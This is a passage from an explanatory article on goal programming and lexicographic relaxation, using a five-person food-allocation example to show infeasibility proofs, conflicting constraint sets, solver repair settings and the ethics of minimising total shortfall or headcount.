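# Goal programming and lexicographic relaxation when not everyone's minimum can be met

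## What does it mean that not everyone's minimum can be met?

Goal programming is a method from operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning under limits. Planners use it when no plan can reach all their goals. They measure how far each plan misses each goal, then look for the plan that misses by the least under some agreed way of combining the misses. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper presented the idea in 1961 to handle planning problems that had no solution. Lexicographic relaxation is a related but stricter method. The planner puts the goals, or the misses, in order and settles each one completely before considering the next, much as one alphabetises words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties.

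The goals here are people's minimums, or floors, such as the litres of water a city promises every household each day or the ration an aid agency promises every refugee. When supply cannot cover all the floors, some will go unmet, and any method for choosing which ones contains a judgement about whose need counts and for how much. Two questions come before that judgement. The first is whether any plan can reach every floor, which mathematics can settle. The second is whether the numbers behind that answer are right and whether they could be changed, which takes more investigation.

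### Floors in a linear program

Planners usually write floors into a linear program. Its decision variables are the quantities the planner controls, such as kilos of lentils in a ration. Its constraints are conditions on those quantities, such as a minimum amount of protein or a maximum budget. Its objective is the quantity to minimize or maximize, often cost. "Linear" means that the constraints and the objective only multiply the variables by fixed numbers and add the results. The plans that satisfy every constraint make up the feasible set, and a solver is software that searches this set for the best plan.

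Nutritionists routinely work this way. *Designing Nutritionally Adequate and Climate-Friendly Diets*, a study of Swedish adolescents, treats the amount of each food as a variable and the recommended intakes as obligatory constraints. *Relevance of Mathematical Optimization as a Tool for Diet Modeling*, a scoping review, covers 30 diet-planning studies from sub-Saharan Africa, of which 24 used linear programming and 6 used goal programming.

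A much smaller case shows how floors can be impossible to meet together. Five people, A, B, C, D and E, hold 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 units of some good, say food for the week. Each person's floor is 10 units, and a store has 18 units to hand out. The number of units A receives from the store is x_A, the number B receives is x_B, and so on.

| Person | Holds | Floor | Needs | The floor as a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
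| A | 8 | 10 | 2 | x_A ≥ 2 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 4 | x_B ≥ 4 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 6 | x_C ≥ 6 |
| D | 2 | 10 | 8 | x_D ≥ 8 |
| E | 0 | 10 | 10 | x_E ≥ 10 |

The total allocated cannot exceed the store's supply, so x_A + x_B + x_C + x_D + x_E ≤ 18. Nobody can receive a negative amount, which rules out taking food from A to feed E.

The five needs total 30 units. If the store held 40 units, the feasible set would contain infinitely many plans, and an objective such as the lowest transport cost would pick one. At exactly 30 units, the set would contain only the plan that hands out 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. At 18 units, it is empty. Murty's *Theorems of Alternatives for Systems of Linear Constraints* defines a system of constraints as infeasible if no solution satisfies all of them. The objective plays no part in this, so the problem is infeasible whether the planner wants the cheapest plan or the fastest.

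Infeasibility is a property of the constraints taken together. In the example, the store could bring any one of the five up to the floor of 10, and it could bring up both D and E, which together need exactly 18, but it cannot meet all five floors at once.

A person's shortfall is how far below the floor they end up, or zero if they reach it. Suppose the store splits its 18 units evenly, giving each person 3.6. A ends at 11.6 and has no shortfall. B, C, D and E end at 9.6, 7.6, 5.6 and 3.6, so their shortfalls are 0.4, 2.4, 4.4 and 6.4, which add up to 13.6. The total can't go below 12, because bringing everyone up to the floor takes 30 units and the store has only 18. The even split exceeds that minimum by 1.6 because it gives A 1.6 units more than A needs to reach the floor.

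The planner adds a deviation variable to each floor to track shortfalls. D's constraint becomes x_D + d_D ≥ 8, where d_D cannot be negative. If D receives 5 units, d_D must be at least 3, and a program that keeps d_D as small as possible will set it to exactly 3. *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* (Chinneck, 2007) calls these "elastic variables". A target that the plan should hit exactly needs two variables, one for falling short and one for going over. A floor needs only the first, because A's extra 1.6 is a problem only because B, C, D or E could have used it.

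The deviation variable turns a hard constraint, which no plan may break, into a soft one, which a plan may break at a stated penalty. With all five floors soft, the program always has a solution. Even handing out nothing is a solution, though a very bad one, with shortfalls of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The supply limit has to stay hard as long as the store holds only 18 units, because a penalty can't add to the stock.

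### Proving that no plan exists

When linear constraints can't all be met, there is always a short proof, so a planner can know that no plan exists rather than only that nobody has found one yet. Here, the five minimums add up to 30, so meeting them all requires handing out at least 30. The supply limit is 18, so no plan can satisfy every constraint.

Gyula Farkas, a physicist at the University of Kolozsvár, proved what is now called Farkas' lemma at the start of the twentieth century while studying mechanical equilibrium, as Murty relates. The lemma states that exactly one of two things is true of any set of linear constraints: either it has a solution, or the constraints can be multiplied by non-negative numbers and added to give a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. The list of multipliers is a Farkas certificate, which *Farkas Certificates in CPLEX* (2011), a post on the operations research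 blog OR in OB World, defines as a vector of constraint multipliers that proves a linear program infeasible.

Every multiplier in the example is 1, but other cases need different ones. If half of what is sent to E spoils on the road, E's floor becomes 0.5 × x_E ≥ 10, and the planner multiplies it by 2 to get x_E ≥ 20 before adding it to the other floors. The total need, counted in units that leave the store, rises from 30 to 40.

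Anyone can check an infeasibility certificate by hand without trusting the solver that produced it, which matters a good deal to someone told that there was not enough to go round. But the certificate proves only that the minimums can't all be met with the numbers entered in the program. It would still be valid if a clerk had typed 18 where the ledger had 81.

### Which floors conflict

The five floors add up to more than the supply, but C, D and E alone already exceed it, since they need 24 units. If the planner drops any one of those three floors, the supply covers the other two. Operations researchers call such a group an irreducible infeasible subset (IIS), a set of constraints that cannot all be met together but can be once any one of them is removed. The same problem may have another IIS with fewer members.

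The example has five of them, each taken together with the supply limit.

| Floors in the subset | Units they need | Excess over 18 | People it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 20 | 2 | E |
| B, C, E | 20 | 2 | A, D |
| A, D, E | 20 | 2 | B, C |
| B, D, E | 22 | 4 | A, C |
| C, D, E | 24 | 6 | A, B |

MOSEK's *Irreducible Infeasible Set (IIS)*, a notebook from a solver company, notes that such subsets can overlap and differ in size, as they do here. The count of five subsets assumes that the ban on negative amounts can't be relaxed. Gurobi, which makes another widely used solver, includes limits on single variables among the constraints that can be relaxed. Under that definition, the example has ten subsets, one of which contains all five floors.

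A solver asked to explain an infeasible model normally returns just one IIS, and Gurobi warns that it may not be the one with the fewest constraints. Some software will list them all, and FICO's code example *Irreducible Infeasible Sets* shows how to request this from its Xpress solver. Returning only one matters here because every row of the table leaves somebody out. A planner who sees "A, B, C, D" will think about those four, but the list omits E, who has nothing. It also looks from that row as if 2 more units would be enough, when 12 are needed.

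Which row comes up can depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the names. Chinneck describes a standard procedure, the deletion filter, which removes each constraint in turn and tests whether the rest are still infeasible. If they are, the filter discards that constraint for good. If not, the constraint is essential to the conflict and the filter puts it back. Suppose the filter tests the five floors in the order A to E and keeps the supply limit throughout. Without A, the others need 28, which is more than the store can cover, so the filter discards A. Without B as well, C, D and E need 24, which is still too much, so it discards B. Without C, D and E need 18, which the store can cover, so C stays. D and E stay for the same reason, and the result is C, D, E. In the order E to A, the filter discards E first and keeps everyone else, so the result is A, B, C, D.

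Identifying one conflict also does not restore feasibility. The planner must delete at least one constraint from every IIS, as *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) states in a statistical setting, because any IIS left intact is still contradictory. If the planner drops only C's floor, A, D and E still need 20 units when only 18 are available. No person appears in all five rows, so dropping one floor is never enough. Dropping two floors works for six pairs: A and E, B and D, B and E, C and D, C and E, or D and E. Dropping A, B and C together also works, and restoring any one of those floors would bring back a conflict.

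Chinneck's cycle for using these subsets is to isolate one IIS, repair it, and repeat until the model is feasible. If a planner chooses repairs without considering the people affected, an arbitrary rule, rather than a judgment about fairness, can decide whose floor is met. If the order stays A to E and the planner always drops the floor of the first person listed, the filter gives C, D, E, so C's floor goes. It then gives B, D, E, so B's goes, and finally A, D, E, so A's goes. D and E get everything they need and the other three get nothing. If the planner always drops the last person's floor instead, the filter gives C, D, E, so E's floor goes, and then A, B, C, D, so D's goes. The three best-off people reach their floors, while the two worst-off share the 6 units left over.

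On large problems, the smallest set of constraints to drop is hard to find. Chinneck cites proofs from the 1990s that the task is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. Once a conflict is found, it still has to be explained. *Finding a Useful Subset of Constraints for Analysis in an Infeasible Linear Program* left this to "humans or artificially intelligent assistants", and Chen, Constante-Flores and Li (2023) used a chatbot for it in *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models*.

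### Scarcity or a mistake

So far we have taken the 18, the 10 and the holdings as given, but they should be checked before anyone loses their minimum. The manual of SCIP, another solver, lists three reasons a model may have no solution: an error in the input data, a wrong formulation, or a problem that is inherently infeasible. Gurobi reports that when a model that should have a solution has none, the most common cause it sees is a modelling error by the user. That is based on support requests, which come from people whose results surprised them, so it is a poor guide to how often a shortage is real, but it is still a good reason to check.

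A data error can make a solver flag the wrong constraint. Yet Another Math Programming Consultant's blog post *The best way to debug infeasible models* (2018) starts from a small transport problem in which two plants can ship 350 and 600 units and three cities want 325, 300 and 275. Total supply is 950 and total demand is 900, so a plan exists. The post then deliberately enters both capacities at 80% of their true value, 280 and 480, which cuts supply to 760 and makes the model infeasible by 140. Two solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX, each return an IIS that contains every constraint in the model, which is correct but doesn't help find the error. Two others report a single violated constraint, Topeka's demand, as short by 140, although Topeka's figure is correct. If Topeka were a person and the demand that person's minimum, a planner who took this output at face value would have picked someone to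 go without because the plants' figures were wrong. Andersen (2013), in the MOSEK technical report *How to use Farkas' lemma to say something important*, calls it a "common, but dangerous" practice to read the cause of infeasibility off the solution that the software prints.

The post finds the error by fixing the shipments at the values of a plan that was feasible with the true data and checking which constraints now fail. Both capacity limits fail, one by 45 units and the other by 95, while all the demands are met, which points to the capacities. Gurobi gives the same advice and adds that if the known plan fails, the model probably contains an error. For the five people, the obvious plan to test is last month's distribution. If it brought everyone to 10 and now exceeds the supply limit by 12, either the store has shrunk or someone has miscounted it, and a recount would show which.

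Quicker tests can come before that one. Comparing total need with total supply takes one line of code, and the blog post recommends building it in so that the solver never starts on an impossible instance. Gurobi suggests looking most closely at figures that change often, that users typed in, or that someone edited recently. Solvers can also loosen an infeasible model automatically, and Gurobi's *Handling Challenging Models* recommends these trial relaxations for finding errors in the input data, since the size and place of the violations can help locate the mistake. The output of a trial run looks exactly like a plan, though, so a list of shortfalls computed to find a typing error could be mistaken for one and should not reach the people on it.

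A model with correct data can still be infeasible when the constraint that should be relaxed is something other than a floor. In *Could Dietary Goals and Climate Change Mitigation Be Achieved Through Optimized Diet?*, Italian researchers looked for a healthy diet with low greenhouse gas emissions, close enough to what people already eat to be acceptable. The program found one for men but none for women. The researchers suspected iron, because the floor was far higher for women, and when they removed it the program found a diet. They then calculated the most iron that any diet could supply within the remaining constraints, which was 11.8 mg a day, compared with the original floor of 17 to 19 mg. They left out the iron floor and kept the other constraints.

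*Optimisation modelling to improve the diets of First Nations individuals* also found no solution for women, in Canada, when energy and cost had to stay at or below those of the diet they were already eating. The researchers raised the energy limit until a solution appeared. Both this fix and the earlier one are defensible, but the earlier one gives up a nutrient that women need, while this one allows them more calories. In both cases the infeasibility came from the combination of conditions, not from any food being unavailable. A planner who asks only which minimum to drop has already accepted all the other conditions.

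How serious a shortfall is depends partly on how the floor was set. The Swedish study takes its floors from recommendations that cover the needs of 97.5% of the population, so most people need less than the floor. A diet that just misses such a floor is less alarming than one below what the average person needs, so a planner should know which kind of floor the model uses before trading one person's floor against another's. Lowering a floor just to make the model feasible hides the shortfall without giving anyone more food.

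Waste can also cause the shortfall. If 30 units leave the warehouse and 12 rot on the way, 18 arrive. The Farkas certificate is a valid proof that 18 units can't meet everyone's minimum, but the useful repair is a better truck. Planners can miss this because the program includes the supply limit as a single number, without the losses that lowered it.

A budget is the most common example of a limit that looks fixed but is partly a choice. *An Optimization Tool to Formulate Diets within a Supplementary Nutrition Program* describes software that helps Indian officials plan meals for children aged 1 to 6 at 8 rupees per child per day. The paper reports that a varied diet is sometimes impossible at that price, and officials must then find other ways to meet the nutrient recommendations. The program's rules are also hard to satisfy because they require 15 to 20 g each of protein and fat within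 400 kcal. The program can therefore fail because of its budget or its nutrient rules, and a larger budget would address only the first problem.

One way to expose a budget limit is to keep every floor hard, drop the supply limit, and compute the least supply that would meet every floor. For the five people, that is 30. *Bi-objective goal programming for balancing costs vs. nutritional adequacy* explains that humanitarian planners do this with diets by computing the lowest possible cost of a nutritious diet and comparing it with what households earn. The transport example does something similar. Its author makes supply soft instead of demand, so the model can buy extra units at a steep price of 999 each, and it buys 140. With the same arithmetic, planners can find the cost of meeting every floor by softening supply, or find who would fall short by softening the floors. Whoever could pay that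 cost ought to see it before anyone decides who falls short.

International human rights law places the burden of proof similarly. In a 1990 general comment on states' obligations, excerpted by Right to Education, the UN's Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires a state that blames a lack of resources for failing to meet minimum obligations to demonstrate that it made every effort to use all the resources at its disposal, with those minimums as a priority. The underlying treaty also commits states to act both individually and through international assistance and cooperation (United Nations, 2017), so a state's own stock does not by itself determine the supply figure. Even where resources are demonstrably inadequate, the Committee expects the state to monitor how far it falls short. The deviation variables in a goal program can serve this purpose if somebody reads them afterwards.

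Suppose the planner has counted the store, checked last month's plan against the model, fixed the truck and asked for more money, and the figure is still 18. The floors are the only constraints left to soften, and the five people will together fall at least 12 units short of them.

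## What happens if the total shortfall is minimised?

With only 18 units to hand out, the planner has to decide who goes without. The simplest rule is to minimise the sum of the shortfalls, which is at least 12 here, regardless of who falls short. The planner can also weight some people's shortfalls more heavily than others'. Goal programming started with this rule, and solvers still offer it as a way to repair infeasible models.

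### From salaries to shortages

Goal programming grew out of fitting formulas to data. In *Optimal Estimation of Executive Compensation by Linear Programming* (1955), Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson used linear programming to estimate parameters where least squares was difficult or impossible to apply. Least squares, the usual method, minimises the sum of the squared errors. They instead minimised the sum of the sizes of the errors without squaring them, which a linear program can do. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues trace the idea of goal programming to that article in *Explicit Solutions in Convex Goal Programming* (1974).

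Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations*, date the method to about 1952 and its name to an appendix of their 1961 textbook. The mathematics changed little when the method moved from data to infeasible plans, with targets replacing data points. Charnes and Cooper wanted a method that was "strong and rugged and easy to use", and by the mid-1970s they had applied it to the US Navy's civilian workforce and the Coast Guard's monitoring of oil transfers. Colapinto, Jayaraman and Marsiglio (2015), in *Multi-criteria decision analysis with goal programming in engineering, management and social sciences*, review uses from choosing suppliers to scheduling factories.

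In statistics, a formula fitted by minimising the plain sum of misses is little affected by one point far from the rest, whereas a formula fitted by minimising the sum of squared misses is pulled towards it. Statisticians often like the first property because a stray point may be a recording error. When the points are people, the same property means that E, who has nothing, has little influence on the result.

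### The weighted formula

The general form that Charnes and Cooper give is

minimise Σᵢ (wᵢ⁺dᵢ⁺ + wᵢ⁻dᵢ⁻)

subject to Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ − dᵢ⁺ + dᵢ⁻ = gᵢ for every goal i, with no d below zero.

Here xⱼ is a quantity the planner controls, aᵢⱼ is the amount each unit of it contributes to goal i, and gᵢ is the target. The deviation variables dᵢ⁺ and dᵢ⁻ are the overshoot and the undershoot, and the weights wᵢ⁺ and wᵢ⁻ are the penalties per unit of each. Only undershoot matters for a floor, so for the five people the problem reduces to minimising w_A·d_A + w_B·d_B + w_C·d_C + w_D·d_D + w_E·d_E, subject to the same softened floors and hard supply limit as before.

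FICO's *Archimedean Goal Programming Using Constraints* works through a small case with two variables. One hard limit, 100x + 60y ≤ 600, stands over three goals:

| Goal | Target | Penalty per unit missed | Value at x = 6, y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7x + 3y at least 40 | 8 | 42 |
| 2 | 10x + 5y exactly 60 | 3 | 60 |
| 3 | 5x + 4y at least 35 | 1 | 30 |

The best plan is x = 6 and y = 0. It meets the first two goals and misses the third by 5, for a total penalty of 5. Missing the third goal adds the least penalty, so it remains the only goal missed until its penalty passes 3. At a penalty of 4, the best plan changes to x = 5 and y = 1.67, which still meets goal 1 but misses goal 2 by 1.67 and goal 3 by 3.33.

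"Archimedean" in the title means that every missed unit has a finite penalty, so enough missed units of a minor goal can outweigh a missed unit of a major one. At FICO's penalties, a plan may miss goal 1 by one unit if that reduces the miss on goal 3 by more than 8 units. A planner who thinks some minimums should never be sacrificed to meet others needs a different kind of priority, in which no miss on a minor goal, however large, can outweigh a miss on a major one.

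FICO also misstates goal 3 at first, as "at most 35", though the program and the solution both use "at least 35". If the goal were "at most 35", x = 6 and y = 0 would meet every goal and nothing would need relaxing.

### Equal weights leave the choice open

Suppose every weight is 1. The total shortfall is then 12 for any plan that hands out all 18 units and gives nobody more than they need. Three such plans are very different from one another:

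| Plan | A | B | C | D | E | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill D and E | 8 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Fill A, B and C, then D in part | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Spread the units | 8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 12 |

The rule excludes only waste, such as the 1.6 surplus units that A received under the even split. Charnes and colleagues prove that cutting any quantity back to its target never makes the total worse, provided the cut breaks no other constraint.

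The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, returns a single plan, which is a corner of the set of best plans. At each corner of this set, at most one person gets part of their need, and everyone else gets all of it or nothing. There are 20 corners. In 17 of them one person gets part of their need, and in the other three the 18 units exactly cover the needs of the people served, as when D and E both get their full need. The spread plan isn't a corner, so the simplex method will never return it, although its total shortfall is just as small. Which corner the method returns can be as arbitrary as which conflict the deletion filter reports.

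Unequal weights determine the order in which people's goals are met. For problems with a single shared resource, Charnes and Cooper give the solution directly. It fills each goal completely, from the heaviest weight to the lightest, until the resource runs out, so at most one goal is partly filled. If the weights are 5 for E, 4 for D, 3 for C, 2 for B and 1 for A, then E receives 10 units, D receives 8, and the others keep what they have.

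The proof in Charnes and colleagues uses the effect of one extra unit of the resource. If the store held 20 units instead of 18, C would get the last 2, and each would reduce the weighted total shortfall by C's weight, 3. A unit given to E or D reduces the total by more than 3, so the plan meets their minimums in full. A unit given to A or B reduces it by less, so they get nothing. Any other plan would have to move units to people for whom they reduce the total by less, which would raise it.

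### One setting in a solver

Solver users rarely write the deviation variables themselves. Gurobi's *Infeasibility Analysis* describes a routine that adds them to an infeasible model automatically. The user picks which constraints may be violated, sets a penalty for each, and chooses how to measure the violations through a parameter called relaxobjtype. At 0 the routine minimises the sum of the violations, at 1 the sum of their squares, and at 2 the number of constraints violated.

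These settings are technical options in a refinery model, but when the constraints are people's floors, each is a position on what people owe one another under scarcity. At 0, a missing unit counts the same whoever misses it. At 1, it counts for more the further that person is below their floor. Cutting a shortfall from 10 to 9 reduces the sum of squares by 19 (100 − 81), while cutting one from 2 to 1 reduces it by only 3. At 2, only the number of people below their floor counts. The software treats a person's floor and a pipe's capacity alike, so a programmer can take a side in an old moral dispute by leaving the setting at 0.

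The same routine has an option, minrelax, that breaks ties. It finds the smallest possible violation, adds a constraint that holds the violation at that level, and then optimises the model's original objective. If that objective were transport cost for the five people, the routine would return the plan that is cheapest to deliver among those with a total shortfall of 12, so people who live closer to the store would get priority.

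A small example from Gurobi shows the effect. In it, x must equal y, x must lie between 1 and 2, y must be at least 3, and the objective is to minimise x + y. The least total violation is 1, and several repairs achieve it: raising x to 3, lowering y to 2, or letting x and y differ by 1. Minimising x + y then selects x = y = 2, which violates only the minimum on y, and any objective that rewards using less tends to violate minimums in the same way.

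### When E is costly to reach

Suppose again that half of what is sent to E spoils on the road, so each unit delivered to E uses two units of supply. The supply limit becomes x_A + x_B + x_C + x_D + 2x_E ≤ 18. With equal weights, the total shortfall now depends on who receives the supply, because a unit sent to A, B, C or D removes a whole unit of shortfall and a unit sent to E removes only half. Those four need 20 units, more than the store holds, so the sum rule gives E nothing. The total shortfall is 12, made up of 10 for E and 2 among the others.

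E would still get nothing if each unit delivered to it took 1.01 units of supply instead of 2, because the rule first fills the needs that take the least supply per unit, and the supply runs out before it reaches E. A Navy staffing problem in Charnes and Cooper shows the same pattern. The plan sets targets for two types of worker in two periods under a fixed limit, of which each worker of the first type uses 15 units and each of the second type 13. In the second period the targets are 70 and 300 and the limit is 4,000, which is 950 too little. With equal weights, the solution cuts the first type from 70 to 44, the lowest number the model allows, before it cuts the second type to about 257. In the first period the limit is only 50 units too small, and the entire cut again falls on the first type, which leaves the plan 3.3 workers short instead of the 3.8 it would be if the cut fell on the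 second type.

Minimising the sum of squared shortfalls changes E's position a great deal. The best plan allocates supply so that moving any of it elsewhere would not reduce that sum. Delivering a unit to E takes twice as much supply, so E's shortfall is twice that of the others who receive supply. A gets nothing because it starts only 2 units short, less than anyone else ends up. B, C and D each end 2.86 short, and E ends 5.71 short. The 18 units of supply are split into 1.14 for B, 3.14 for C, 5.14 for D and 8.57 for E, of which 4.29 reaches E.

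| Rule, when a unit for E costs two | A | B | C | D | E | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights (one of several plans) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Sum of squares, equal weights | 8 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 16.3 |
| Sum, with E's weight just above 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 21 |

Minimising squared shortfalls gives E 4.3 units but takes 8.6 from the others, so the total shortfall rises by 4.3. If each unit for E took 10 units of supply, though, the squares rule would give E only about 0.2 units and leave everyone else at about 9, which for E is nearly the same result as minimising the total.

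The last row shows that weights give only coarse control. As long as E's weight is below 2, E gets nothing. Once it passes 2, E is served first, and all 18 units go down the bad road so that 9 can arrive. Under the sum rule, no weight guarantees E an intermediate amount such as 4 or 5. A planner who wants that result has to change the shape of the penalty.

Charnes and Cooper do this within linear programming by letting the penalty per unit missed rise in steps. For the Coast Guard they drew a penalty that was flat while inspectors monitored between 20% and 40% of oil transfers and had a different slope in each stretch outside that range. For the five people, the penalty could be 1 for each of the first 5 units a person is short and 3 for every unit beyond that. D then gets 3 units and C gets 1, which brings both up to 5. E gets 5, which uses 10 units. The remaining four units can be split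 in any way among A, B, C and D without changing the total penalty. Everyone has at least 5, and the total shortfall is 17. Planners can explain a step to the people it affects more easily than a squared penalty, although somebody still has to choose where to put the step.

The smallest possible total shortfall is 12 whether half of E's food spoils on the bad road or none does. A planner who judges the programme by that figure would see no benefit from repairing the road, because the sum rule had already stopped sending anything along it. Under the squares rule, the same repair raises E from 4.3 to 7.5 and lowers the total shortfall from 16.3 to 12.

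### What the weights decide

Weights set the rate at which the planner trades one shortfall against another. If E's weight is 2 and A's is 1, the planner would let A fall up to 2 more units short to reduce E's shortfall by one unit. A planner who sets no weights still trades shortfalls one for one.

The choice of units can set these rates by accident. Suppose a plan sets each person's floor at 15 litres of water and half a kilo of food. If shortfalls are added in these units, a missing litre counts the same as a missing kilo. A person who gets no food then adds 0.5 to the total, the same as a person who is half a litre short of water, which is only a thirtieth of the floor. If someone rewrites the food column in grams, the same missing food adds 500. The plan may change completely, although nobody has changed their view of how much food matters.

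The usual remedy is to normalise the shortfalls, dividing each by a reference figure so that goals in different units can be compared. Two reference figures are common, and both affect who gets food.

Dividing by the floor turns shortfalls into percentages, so shortfalls in litres and kilos can be added together, but it works against people with high floors. For example, a store has 10 units and two people have nothing, one with a floor of 10 and the other with a floor of 20 because of an illness. Giving the units to the first person cuts the total shortfall by 100 percentage points, while giving them to the second cuts it by 50. Minimising the total therefore gives everything to the person who needs less. The planner raised the second person's floor to protect them, but dividing by that floor makes each unit they lack count half as much.

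Each shortfall can be divided by its goal's range, which is the distance between the best and worst values the goal can take in any possible plan. In the original example, A's shortfall can run from 2 down to 0 and E's from 10 down to 0, so one unit removes half of A's range but only a tenth of E's. The rule fills A, B and C, gives D the remaining 6 units, and gives E nothing. The floors are equal in this example, so raw units and percentages both leave all the ties in place. Dividing by the range settles every tie in favour of whoever started closest to the floor. Someone could reach this result by following standard advice on scaling, without intending to favour the better off.

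Charnes and Cooper acknowledge that the Coast Guard penalty reflects partly the planners' confidence in their data and partly the "subjective judgments and preferences" of the programme's managers. Relying on such judgement is reasonable for an inspection schedule, where the managers also answer for the result, but it is harder to accept when the people who bear the shortfall never see the penalty curve.

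### Total shortfall as an ethical view

Philosophers have a close counterpart to this rule. *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer, 2021) describes sufficientarianism as the view that justice requires that everyone have enough. The store can't give everyone enough with 18 units, so a sufficientarian advising the planner needs a way to rank plans that leave someone short.

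Kamaga, Cato and Bossert (2021), in *Critical‐level Sufficientarianism*, study a class of principles that supply such a ranking. These principles measure each person's wellbeing as a gain or loss relative to a threshold, after passing it through a mathematical transformation. For people below the threshold, the idea comes down to a sum:

total loss = Σ [g(θ) − g(uᵢ)], taken over everyone with uᵢ below θ

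where uᵢ is person i's wellbeing, θ is the threshold and g is the transformation. The smaller the total loss, the better.

Choosing the function g has the same effect as choosing the solver's setting. If g leaves wellbeing as it is, the loss is the plain shortfall θ − uᵢ and the ranking matches the sum rule. If g(u) is −(θ − u)² below the threshold, the loss is the squared shortfall. Both functions rise with a person's wellbeing, so both count a smaller shortfall as better, but only the second gives a unit of wellbeing more weight when it goes to someone who has less.

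*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) reports that virtually all sufficientarians give priority to people below the threshold, and that many want this priority to grow with the distance below it. The plain sum gives priority to people below the threshold, since it gives no credit for lifting anyone above it, but that priority does not grow with distance. Sufficientarians who want it to grow would reject setting 0 and could accept setting 1.

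The match between the two fields is not exact, because the planner counts units of food and the philosophers count wellbeing. If going from 2 units of food to 3 does a person far more good than going from 8 to 9, then even someone who thinks all wellbeing counts equally should put a steeper penalty on deep shortfalls of food. A planner can therefore have two separate reasons for squaring, a fact about hunger that doctors could check and a moral view that the worst off have priority. It helps to know which reason is behind a given penalty, because new medical evidence should lead the planner to revise the penalty only in the first case.

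Kamaga and colleagues note that their principles originate in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. A planner faces a similar comparison when someone dies. If E dies of hunger and drops off the list, next month's total shortfall falls by 10, and the death counts as an improvement under the sum rule. A programme that reports each month's total shortfall only for people still registered will produce such figures, though nobody intends it. The planner can prevent this by keeping everyone who was on the list at the start and counting anyone who died at the full shortfall.

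### Is a missing unit the same wherever it falls?

The strongest argument for the sum rule assumes that the planner has no reason to think a missing unit harms one person more than another. If harm is proportional to shortfall, the plan with the least total shortfall does the least harm, and any other plan makes some people worse off to change how the shortfall is distributed. On the bad road, the squares plan gives E 4.3 units and takes 8.6 from people who are also below their floors. The planner would have to justify to D why they get 7.1 units when they could have had 10.

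The rule also has practical merits. When there is one shared resource, planners can solve it by hand with the sorting procedure. It never wastes supply that could reduce a shortfall, and it gives supply a marginal value that anyone can check. It also protects most people from losing out to one person whose claim needs a great deal of supply. With E's weight just above 2, four people get nothing so that E can reach 9, which the unweighted sum would never allow.

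The sum rule assumes that harm is proportional to shortfall, which is hard to believe for food, water and medical care. A floor usually includes a safety margin, so the last unit below it often matters little, whereas the first unit above zero can keep someone alive. Under the sum rule these units count equally, so if E needs even slightly more of the store per unit than the others, the rule fills four people's safety margins and leaves E with nothing. Defenders can fairly reply that the problem is the measurement, and that a planner who counted harm instead of units would get a better answer from the same rule. In practice the objection still holds, because the software's setting 0 applies a linear penalty to units of food, and a planner has to replace it with a curved or stepped one to count harm properly.

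Minimising the total shortfall can also leave people who are costly to reach with nothing. That cost often comes from earlier neglect, such as a road nobody repaired or a clinic nobody built, so using it to decide who eats harms the same people again. It is also true that food is scarce now, whatever the reason, and that 18 delivered units do more good than 13.7. These considerations conflict most when the plan repeats every month, because a rule that sends nothing down the road also gives nobody a reason to repair it.

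Ogryczak (1997), in *Preemptive Reference Point Method*, objects that goal programming in general can return Pareto-inefficient plans, meaning plans that could be improved on one objective without giving up anything on another. This happens because the method only minimises the distance to the targets and gives no credit for exceeding them. Under scarcity this rarely matters, because every spare unit still reduces somebody's shortfall. It can matter if the shortage has a different cause. Suppose the store holds 40 units but a flood has cut E off completely. A, B, C and D need 20 units in total to reach their floors, and E can't be helped, so the sum rule scores giving the other 20 units away the same as letting them rot. Ogryczak's fix is to add lower-ranked objectives that reward exceeding the targets once the shortfalls are as small as possible. In the flood, that would send the surplus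 to people who can use it, or into storage until the water goes down.

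## What happens if the number of people left short is minimised?

A planner can minimise the number of people left below their floor, rather than the total shortfall as the sum rule does. Gurobi's repair routine does this at setting 2. This headcount rule suits a planner who thinks that reaching the floor makes a real difference to someone's life but getting part of the way makes none. It is harder to compute than the sum rule and usually helps different people.

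### One yes-or-no variable per person

The headcount rule replaces the deviation variable d_D with a variable y_D that can only be 0 or 1, where 1 means that the plan gives up on D's floor. For the five people the program is

minimise y_A + y_B + y_C + y_D + y_E

subject to

x_A + 2y_A ≥ 2, x_B + 4y_B ≥ 4, x_C + 6y_C ≥ 6, x_D + 8y_D ≥ 8, x_E + 10y_E ≥ 10

x_A + x_B + x_C + x_D + x_E ≤ 18, with no x below zero and every y either 0 or 1.

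If y_D is 0, D's constraint is the original floor. If y_D is 1, the constraint becomes x_D + 8 ≥ 8, which holds whatever D receives. The number in front of each y, called a "big M", only has to be large enough to switch the floor off. The smallest number that works here is each person's need, and a small one is safer because solvers accept a value as whole if it lies within a small tolerance of a whole number, often 0.00001. With the constraint x_E + 1,000,000y_E ≥ 10, for example, y_E = 0.00001 is enough even if E receives no food, and the solver counts E as having reached the floor. Pfetsch (2005), in *Branch-And-Cut for the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem*, mentions the numerical problems typical of this formulation but adds that it becomes quite efficient when the variables have fixed bounds, as they do here, where nobody can receive less than 0 or more than 18.

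### Why counting is harder than adding

A linear program can improve a plan in small steps, but the number of people left short doesn't fall gradually. Raising E from 0 to 9 leaves it unchanged, and the tenth unit lowers it by one. The solver therefore has to choose whose minimums to meet, and there are 32 possible combinations for five people and more than a thousand trillion for fifty.

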